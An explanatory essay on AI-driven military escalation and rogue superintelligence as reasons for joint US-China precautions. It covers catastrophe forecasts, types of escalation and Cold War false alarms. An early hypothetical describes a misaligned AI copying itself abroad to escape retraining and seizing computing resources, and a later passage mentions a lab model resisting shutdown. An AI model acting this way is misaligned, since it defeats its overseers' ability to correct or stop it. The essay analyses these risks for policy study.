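# Whether Rogue Superintelligence and AI-Driven Military Escalation Justify Joint Precautions by the United States and China

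## The two dangers and how they came to be discussed together

The United States and China lead the world in building artificial intelligence (AI), and their presidents have discussed it with each other in recent years. Two dangers are the main reasons it remains on their agenda. The first is that military use of AI could start or widen a war that no government intended. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot promptly correct or stop it. People most fear losing control of a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

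In an imagined case of the first danger, warships of the two countries are shadowing each other near Taiwan. Software on one ship combines radar, satellite pictures and radio traffic, and it rates a missile battery on the coast as about to fire. The rating is wrong because the battery is running a drill, which looks much like preparation for a launch. The captain has perhaps three minutes and no second source to check, and fires first. The other government sees this as an unprovoked attack on its own soil and retaliates. Strategists call this escalation, meaning a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant.

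The second danger is a rogue AI, a system that pursues an aim its developers did not intend and acts to keep pursuing it when people try to correct it. Suppose a company's newest system is better at AI research than any of its staff, and the company uses it to design its successor. In training, the system has picked up an aim slightly different from the one its developers intended (researchers call this misalignment), and nobody notices because its work is good. When engineers see something odd and begin to retrain it, they find that it has already copied itself onto rented computers abroad. The copies keep running and break into other networks for money and computing power, without an order from anyone in either government.

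Neither case has happened. AI-driven military escalation would require only the kind of technology that armed forces already buy, together with bad luck and too little time. The rogue superintelligence case depends on a system more capable than any now in public view, and on several further assumptions about how it would behave. Escalation can also be studied through the long history of wars and near-wars that began in error, while superintelligence has no precedent.

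### Language models and agents

Much of the present worry concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Developers train a network of billions of adjustable numbers to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. They then train it further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but they do not write the model's behaviour line by line and cannot determine it just by inspecting the numbers, so a wrong aim could go unnoticed.

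An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that carries out its instructions. Someone gives the agent a goal, and the model produces an instruction, such as a search or a command to run on a computer. The software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then produces the next instruction, and the process repeats until the agent finishes or someone stops it. An agent with the password to a bank account can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person follows it.

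These systems have improved fast. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that hackers whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, with people stepping in at only a few points. Both feats look modest by December 2026, when the strongest models solve research problems that mathematicians had left open for decades, and agents complete programming jobs that would take a professional a full working day or longer. These systems still fall short of superintelligence, which would need a wide lead over people in nearly every field, and forecasts of when that might come differ by decades. Some of the warnings come from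 inside the industry. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems.

### Where AI sits in armed forces

Military AI is mostly software inside something else. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, describes models that go into sensors, data-management programs and command systems, and that armed forces can use to watch an opponent, to make sense of what they see, and to deliver conventional, cyber and nuclear weapons. Melanie Sisson wrote the piece for a group of American and Chinese specialists who have met since October 2019 under the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in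 Beijing. (Diplomats call such unofficial talks Track II.)

Sensing is the military use of AI furthest from the decision to fire. Programs sort satellite images, sonar recordings and intercepted radio signals in quantities that no staff of analysts could get through. Many of these programs are specialised pattern-recognisers that don't contain a language model. The next step is target identification, in which a program marks a shape in an image as a missile launcher and adds it to a list. The step after that is planning and advice, where language models can summarise reports, compare courses of action and draft orders. A decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker assessments, targets or options and leaves the choice to that person. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which shows sensor feeds, maps and possible targets on one screen. In September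 2026 the trade publication Defense One described Maven in a headline as becoming the Pentagon's "everything app".

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Warships have carried a narrow form of this technology since about 1980, in guns that can shoot down incoming missiles. Newer weapons use some of the same ability in more complicated settings. Some drones in Ukraine finish their approach alone after jamming cuts the link to the pilot, so they fly autonomously toward a target that a person chose. The Swedish manufacturer Saab has tested a fighter jet that uses AI in combat.

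Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. AI matters here mainly in the systems surrounding the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control that decision, but it depends on warnings from sensors and analysis in which software has a growing part. It is also hard to tell where the nuclear system ends. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, in a reply published with Sisson's piece, points out that many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional missions. A program built for conventional war, to track launchers or jam satellites, can therefore affect the nuclear system without anyone having decided that it should.

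The most important distinction in judging any of these uses is whether the system advises or acts. An advisory system's error does damage only if a person acts on it. Sun describes the three usual arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the system waits for a person to approve each action. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. With the human "out of the loop", it acts and nobody can step in. Sun would allow the last for some reconnaissance and supply work, where speed helps and a mistake does not directly kill anyone, but would rule it out for nuclear command and for choosing targets in lethal operations.

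The scheme is useful, but its labels can make a system look safer than it is. Sun also warns that in many systems with a human nominally in or on the loop, the person's role has shrunk to formal approval, with little real chance to intervene. A system that only gives advice is close to acting on its own if nobody has time to check that advice. An agent that reorders spare parts without human approval does act on its own, but the worst it can do is waste money.

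### Why the two dangers share an agenda

The two dangers seem to be matters for different officials. Defence ministries worry about unintended war and have procedures for it that go back to the Cold War, while loss of control depends on how private companies train and test their products. The two are discussed together because either could harm both countries, whoever caused it. A war that began with a fault in one side's software would kill people on both sides, and a rogue AI that spread through computer networks would probably not stay within the country that built it. Each government therefore has a stake in the other's precautions. This is unusual in the rivalry over AI, where on most issues, such as export controls on chips or the theft of trade secrets, one side's gain is the other's loss.

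In another reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, proposes measures against both dangers. Those against military crises include standard procedures for when an AI-enabled platform does something its owner did not intend, and a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command. Kahl also proposes that the two countries work "in parallel" on loss of control, arguing that both want very capable systems to stay under human control. Kahl cites the precedent of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear arsenals while remaining enemies. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, is gloomier about the state of relations but says the countries need to find a way to communicate about the same two subjects, existential risk and human control.

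People who worry about these dangers argue that hurry also contributes to both. A company that fears a competitor may cut short the tests that would have revealed a misaligned system. An army that fears falling behind may field software before it understands how the software fails, or may remove people from its decisions because they are slow. Xiao describes the relationship as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe, so the other responds in kind and both end up worse off.

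The two dangers can also overlap. Sisson, in sorting the technical failures that might start a military crisis, groups "malicious AI" with errors that nobody can identify, so this analysis of military escalation already includes a version of the rogue AI danger. American and Chinese security experts gave more concrete examples in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They warned that an AI system could disrupt a nuclear command network or start a cyberattack on military targets. Leaders in either capital might then have only minutes to judge whether their rival was responsible. These experts belong to a dialogue that helps inform the official talks.

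By then, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming summit, as Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted ten days before Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House. Xi opened the talks by urging both countries to keep AI under "human control", a phrase that fits either danger. The talks produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

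A shared agenda is convenient for diplomats, but it can hide how different the remedies are. A telephone line between capitals might stop a false alarm from becoming a war, but it would not make a misaligned system safe. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safeguards can keep up. It is meant to address loss of control, and would leave in place the targeting software that armies already own. Someone could reasonably accept the case for joint action on one danger but not the other.

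### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

Official papers on these talks can mislead readers because, since September 2026, the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI of every kind. As Croxton (2026) observed in *'Super Intelligence'*, Trump was rebranding AI with an existing term of art, which had the meaning given above.

In June 2026 the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still used "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" in its opening sentence. In September Trump tried out the new name at the United Nations, then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). On 29 September Trump signed an order telling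 federal agencies to use "super intelligence".

Under the order, SI means whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, so only the label changed. That definition, which Giella quotes, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set. It includes spam filters and programs that recommend films. The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

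The effect on diplomacy is visible in the summit papers, where the two governments use different terms for their new dialogue. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese announcement of the same deal, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers to "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" and a channel for "AI-related incidents". When reporters asked about the difference, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China attaches importance to the American position and "respects their choice of the term", which is much weaker than agreeing to use it (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). In the Chinese text, the subject of the leaders' discussion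 remains 人工智能 (artificial intelligence).

The Super Intelligence Dialogue is a dialogue about AI. It may discuss superintelligence in the technical sense, and its stated purpose of exchanging views on risks and benefits does not rule that out. But its name is not evidence that either government considers rogue superintelligence a real prospect.

The confusion also affects American politics. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. He plainly meant the technical sense, but under the definition in Trump's order, the ban would also cover spam filters. Spelling helps somewhat, since the industry usually writes one word and the White House writes two, with capitals. But it is not a reliable guide, because federal agencies mix the terms. Giella found a State Department page that calls a project a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then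 refers to "AI" four times further down. In US government texts from late September 2026 onwards, "super intelligence" is best read as "AI" unless the context shows otherwise.

The case for joint precautions depends on three questions. Is each of the two dangers plausible on its own evidence? Does competition between states and between companies make each more likely? And are there measures the United States and China could take together that would be worthwhile despite their drawbacks and the chance that one side would not comply?

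## What counts as catastrophic and plausible, and what forecasters estimate

Published estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more, partly because people disagree about the world and partly because they use "catastrophic" and "plausible" to mean different things.

### Thresholds of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Today that would be over 800 million people, about ten times the toll of the Second World War. The institute used the same threshold in an earlier forecasting tournament, and defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* uses a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths for nuclear war. The institute also asks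 about a "major harm event", in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

A misread drill near Taiwan might lead to the destruction of a carrier group, which would kill perhaps 7,000 people. The 10% threshold is more than 100,000 times higher. A limited nuclear exchange is harder to classify. A few small warheads used against ships or remote bases would probably kill far fewer than 10 million people, while a few dozen over large cities could kill more than that. Neither would directly kill 800 million. That would take a famine, and scientists disagree about whether smoke from the burning cities would cool the climate enough to cause one on that scale.

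A week-long blackout across the United States might kill hundreds or thousands of people. The American economy produces more than $500 billion of goods and services in a week, so a blackout caused by AI would easily count as a major harm event, but it would meet none of the higher thresholds.

Definitions of catastrophe based on deaths exclude a future in which AI systems make every important decision and people can never take that power back, but nobody dies. Many people would rank such permanent disempowerment among the worst things that could happen. Surveys of AI researchers include it by using the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who gives disempowerment a 5% chance and mass death 1% can therefore answer "1%" to a study that counts only deaths and "about 6%" to one that includes both.

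Loose wording can produce even larger gaps. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reproduces a chart from a survey by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Experts in the survey put the chance of "catastrophic harm" between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8% from false information. False information seems unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, so the respondents presumably had much smaller harms in mind.

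### Three meanings of "plausible"

Calling a danger plausible can mean that nothing known rules it out, that people have observed each step of its mechanism at least once, or that its probability exceeds a stated figure, such as 1% by 2050.

A war started by a software error near Taiwan has an observed mechanism, or close to it. Sensors have misread harmless activity, crews have fired on the wrong target, and governments have retaliated on mistaken information, but nobody has seen AI set off that whole sequence and cause a large war. A rogue superintelligence is logically possible but has no observed mechanism, because nobody has observed a superintelligence.

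A danger can be unlikely even if its mechanism has been observed. If a disaster needs five steps and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening is about 3%. The lack of an observed mechanism also does not prove that a danger is unlikely. Nobody had seen a nuclear explosion before July 1945, but the physicists at Los Alamos had good reasons to expect one.

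People who move between these meanings of "plausible" can misunderstand each other even when everything they say is correct. For example, a believer says that rogue AI is plausible, meaning that no law of nature forbids it, but a sceptic takes this as a claim about probability and asks for evidence. The believer describes a laboratory test in which a model resisted shutdown, which is evidence for one step of a mechanism, and the sceptic replies that no AI has ever taken over a country.

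Teams in the institute's tournament also argued over whether advanced AI had any "plausible mechanism" for causing catastrophe or extinction, according to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the organisers. Those who thought it did listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and added that an AI might need to succeed only once. Sceptics replied that the logistics would be very hard, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions who live in remote places. These objections concern how likely such an outcome is, whereas the list only shows ways it could happen. The objection about remote places also applies only to extinction. It doesn't rule out an AI killing a tenth of humanity, or taking power and leaving remote villages alone.

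People who agree on a probability can still disagree about whether it is high enough to matter. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes an account of the Cuban missile crisis in which the hawks preferred whatever was most likely to get the missiles out, and the doves whatever carried the least risk of nuclear war. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 American national security practitioners in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Respondents set their own limit on the risk they would accept in pushing to keep the American lead in AI, and 61% thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was already at or above that limit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

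### How small yearly chances add up

Some figures look negligible because they cover a single year. If p is the chance of a catastrophe in any one year, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the yearly chance is 0.5%, the chance of at least one such event in fifty years is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. Halving the yearly chance to 0.25% would lower the fifty-year chance to about 12%.

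The formula assumes that p is the same every year and that a safe year is no evidence about the next one. Not knowing p matters much more than p being higher in a crisis and lower in between, because the long-run chance depends mostly on the average rate. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the true rate is 5% a year, and nine in ten that it is zero. The average is still 0.5%, but the fifty-year chance is only about 9%, because there is a nine-in-ten chance that the disaster never happens. Each quiet year would also be some evidence that the true rate is zero. Applying the formula to a guessed yearly rate therefore treats the guess as more certain than it is.

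### The tournament of 2022

The fullest set of comparable estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. The other 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about political and economic events a year or so ahead. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. Hadshar gives these medians, using the 10% and 5,000-survivor thresholds:

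| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear extinction, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

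The AI experts' medians on the AI questions come from only about 30 people. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Presumably they expected even a very large nuclear war to leave many survivors.

The formula for yearly chances assumes a constant rate, so it fits the superforecasters' nuclear figures in the table but not their AI figures. Their nuclear figures work out at roughly 0.06% a year up to 2030 and 0.07% a year from then to 2050. Their AI figures work out at about 0.001% a year up to 2030 and nearly thirty times that afterwards. They regarded nuclear war as a standing risk but thought an AI catastrophe depended on machines nobody had yet built.

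### Later estimates

In an October 2024 study, Open Nuclear Network and the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed and surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. According to Open Nuclear Network's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median expert estimated 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Those estimates equal constant yearly rates of about 0.25% and 0.05%.

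The superforecasters' 1% for a nuclear catastrophe that kills 10 million people is lower than the 1.83% that superforecasters in the tournament gave to a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. It should be higher, because any war that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 10 million people. The tournament question covered more years, which explains part of the gap, and different people took part. Still, the inconsistency is a reason not to read much into differences of less than a factor of two or three.

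The newest figures for AI come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about catastrophe under two scenarios. By 2030, AI is still only a capable assistant if progress is slow, but can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks if progress is rapid. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe, again with the 10% threshold, at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 under slow progress, and at 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years under rapid progress.

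These forecasts are conditional, so a single estimate depends on how likely each scenario is. Weighting the scenarios equally gives very roughly 6% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the median expert also put catastrophe from any cause at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. The rapid figure for 2030 is higher than the one the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, but the figures for 2050 and 2100 are not. This is a little surprising, because AI improved faster in the four years between the forecasts than most people expected. The panel's wider range of professions may explain it.

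Forecasters consider smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a major harm event by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the sources, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Despite their low estimates in the tournament table, the superforecasters do expect AI to kill people, but they mainly doubt that the harm would reach a tenth of humanity.

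The largest survey to ask AI researchers for a probability of extinction is Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Its 2,778 respondents, who answered in October 2023, had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One version of the question asked for the chance that future AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among the 1,321 respondents who received it, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The survey used four wordings, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey.

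Critics of the survey suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues took steps to reduce and measure this bias, but self-selection can have a large effect. For example, when the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was about 50%.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that this threat is not a top concern for most of them. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now.

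### Individual opinions

The estimates reported in the news are usually higher and come from individuals. In September 2026, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic wrote that there was a 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported the figure as more than 10%. The panel's median expert also gave a 10% chance, but to a far smaller disaster, over the rest of the century, and assuming rapid progress. The researcher may be right, but holds a minority position even among people who study the subject.

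Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an Anthropic researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term but gave no figure.

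Scribner collects several more estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10% to 25%, Elon Musk around 20%, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust, but if the nuclear figures above are roughly right, the risk could still be substantial. Some of these people mean extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, and they often don't state the period. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said 10% to 20% in August 2026 and added that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

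### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for AI in the tournament and for nuclear war in the 2024 study, so the gap cannot be due only to something specific to AI. Part of it is probably self-selection. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to spend a career on it, which would raise the experts' median whether or not the danger is real. Superforecasters have a bias toward expecting continuity, because they earned their reputation on questions where things mostly carried on as before. That bias would mislead them about a technology that breaks with the past.

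Most of the disagreement between the two groups is about what would happen once very capable AI exists, not how soon it will arrive. A survey after the tournament told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI cheap and able enough to replace human labour entirely, would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

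Discussion did little to narrow the disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament gave participants four months of discussion and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither side moved the other much. The Forecasting Research Institute then tried again with 22 people chosen for their opposing views, as described in its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The concerned group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned, but the groups were still about 20 percentage points apart at the end. The institute found moderate evidence that neither misunderstanding nor lack of effort explained the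 disagreement.

The organisers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best that could be answered within a few years was expected to close the gap between the groups by about one percentage point. The groups were closer on the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance that AI would do severe damage to humanity and the concerned group 40%. Some of that agreement arises because the question covered a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. But many of the sceptics seem to expect serious trouble from AI eventually, and doubt mainly that it will come this century.

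Events may change forecasters' minds where arguments have not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how the same experts and superforecasters changed their forecasts of AI's overall effect on society by 2040 over about nine months. Both groups raised their estimates, and the superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much as the experts did.

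### How far to trust the numbers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups also expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, so their errors were not limited to AI.

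The later panel has already had a similar surprise. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In September 2026 Live Science reported that OpenAI's agents had solved one.

The experts did better on AI progress, but the data do not show that they are also right about catastrophe. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought any long-run catastrophe was. Underestimating progress is a reason to give more weight to forecasts that assume rapid progress, but it is weak evidence about what very capable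 AI would do.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to reward the forecasters, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar cautions against giving this much weight, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who have discussed forecasts for years.

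Evidence on very long forecasts is limited. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues evaluated predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, even over decades, but they did no better on changes to national borders. Forecasters had past cases of both to learn from, but they have none for an AI catastrophe.

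A single outcome can hardly settle who was right, either. If the next ten years pass safely, that will be the outcome considered most likely by both the researcher who said 10% and someone who said 0.1%. Testing whether forecasters are well calibrated requires comparing their probabilities with how often events happen across many similar questions, and there will never be many AI catastrophes to count. The medians summarize what informed people believe, and are probably accurate to within a factor of ten at best. Even so, they make it hard to defend calling either danger certain or impossible, and a few per cent this century is an ordinary estimate for each.

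## Accidental and inadvertent escalation, and the argument that AI makes them likelier

Forecasts of nuclear war include wars that a government chooses to start, but concerns about military AI are mostly about wars that nobody chose. Strategists developed terms for different types of unwanted escalation during the Cold War, and these terms are still useful because a precaution against one type may do nothing to prevent another.

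### Types of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, points out that whether an act counts as escalation depends on subjective thresholds. An air force may see bombing a radar site as routine, while the government that owns the radar takes it for the start of a nuclear attack. The study describes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. It counts failures of military discipline as accidents, but unauthorised acts get their own row here because they need a different remedy.

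| Type | What happens | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | One side raises the fighting on purpose, to win, to avoid losing or to send a signal | Deterrence |
| Inadvertent | One side acts on purpose and does not regard the act as escalation, but the other side does | Making thresholds clear |
| Accidental | Someone bombs the wrong target, strays over a boundary or launches by mistake | Training, rules of engagement, reliable equipment |
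| Unauthorised | Someone acts on purpose without permission from above | Discipline, and weapons that need a code from higher command |

The political scientist Barry Posen gave the classic account of the inadvertent type in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). He feared that NATO could fight a conventional war and still threaten the Soviet nuclear force, for example by sinking submarines that carried nuclear missiles or destroying early-warning radars. Moscow might then use its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them, even though NATO had never meant to put them at risk. The same could happen if conventional strikes hit Chinese missiles or satellite links that serve both nuclear and conventional missions.

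The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that states sometimes use the risk of accident on purpose. Few opponents would believe a leader who threatened to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute. But the leader can take a step that might get out of hand, such as ordering ships to confront a blockade, and wait for the opponent to back down. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." The threat works only if the danger is real, so governments in a crisis have a reason to tolerate some risk of accident and, in principle, unreliable automation.

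Some incidents are hard to classify. Suppose a drone crosses a border. Any escalation is accidental if the drone's navigation failed, inadvertent if its operators meant to fly there and thought nobody would mind, and unauthorised if a local commander sent it against orders. The air defence crew on the other side sees the same radar track in every case and has to guess. If the crew and its government let the incident pass, there is no escalation.

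A correct warning that someone misreads is harder to classify. Suppose a radar accurately detects a rocket, officers mistake it for a missile, and their government launches missiles in response. This is deliberate escalation based on a false belief. It isn't accidental, because the government meant to launch, or inadvertent in the usual sense, because the government knew that a missile strike crosses a line. Clearer thresholds would not have prevented it, but better information or more time might have.

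A commander who follows bad advice from software could cause any of the first three types. If the program labels a hospital as a barracks, the resulting strike is an accident. If it identifies a command bunker correctly but omits that the enemy's nuclear forces depend on it, the escalation is inadvertent. If it wrongly predicts an attack and the commander strikes first, the escalation is deliberate. AI could therefore contribute to a war even if no engineer would say it had malfunctioned.

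### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post followed without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A later National Security Archive posting puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. The false data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

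The missiles on the display came from software that simulated a Soviet attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers. The simulation somehow reached the live warning display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of investigation that testers could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The usual story, which the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats, is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. Officers ended the alarm by checking the satellites and radars, which had detected no launches.

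The most famous detail of the November 1979 false alarm may come from a different incident. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other systems showed nothing. The Archive dated this to November 1979, but Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, connects the 3 a.m. call with a false alarm on 3 June 1980 in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

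In the second case, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The system reported one American launch, then others, up to five in all. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstruct the likely cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite watched the American missile fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and an air base in Montana lined up, and high clouds above the base probably reflected sunlight onto the satellite's infrared sensor, producing a signal that looked like rocket exhaust.

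Petrov judged the alarm false because he expected an American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the software well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he had spent much of his time adjusting it, and the military had put the system into service before it was fully ready. The popular claim that Petrov saved the world probably goes too far, because several levels of command stood between the bunker and any decision to launch, and Soviet practice was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

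In the third case, the sensors worked properly. On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Officers at a radar station in north-western Russia thought it resembled a Trident II, a missile carried by American submarines, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Seeing only one missile was not reassuring, because Russian planners had considered an attack that began with a single high-altitude explosion to blind their radars. The scientists had notified Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Within minutes, the crews' tracking showed the rocket heading away from Russia.

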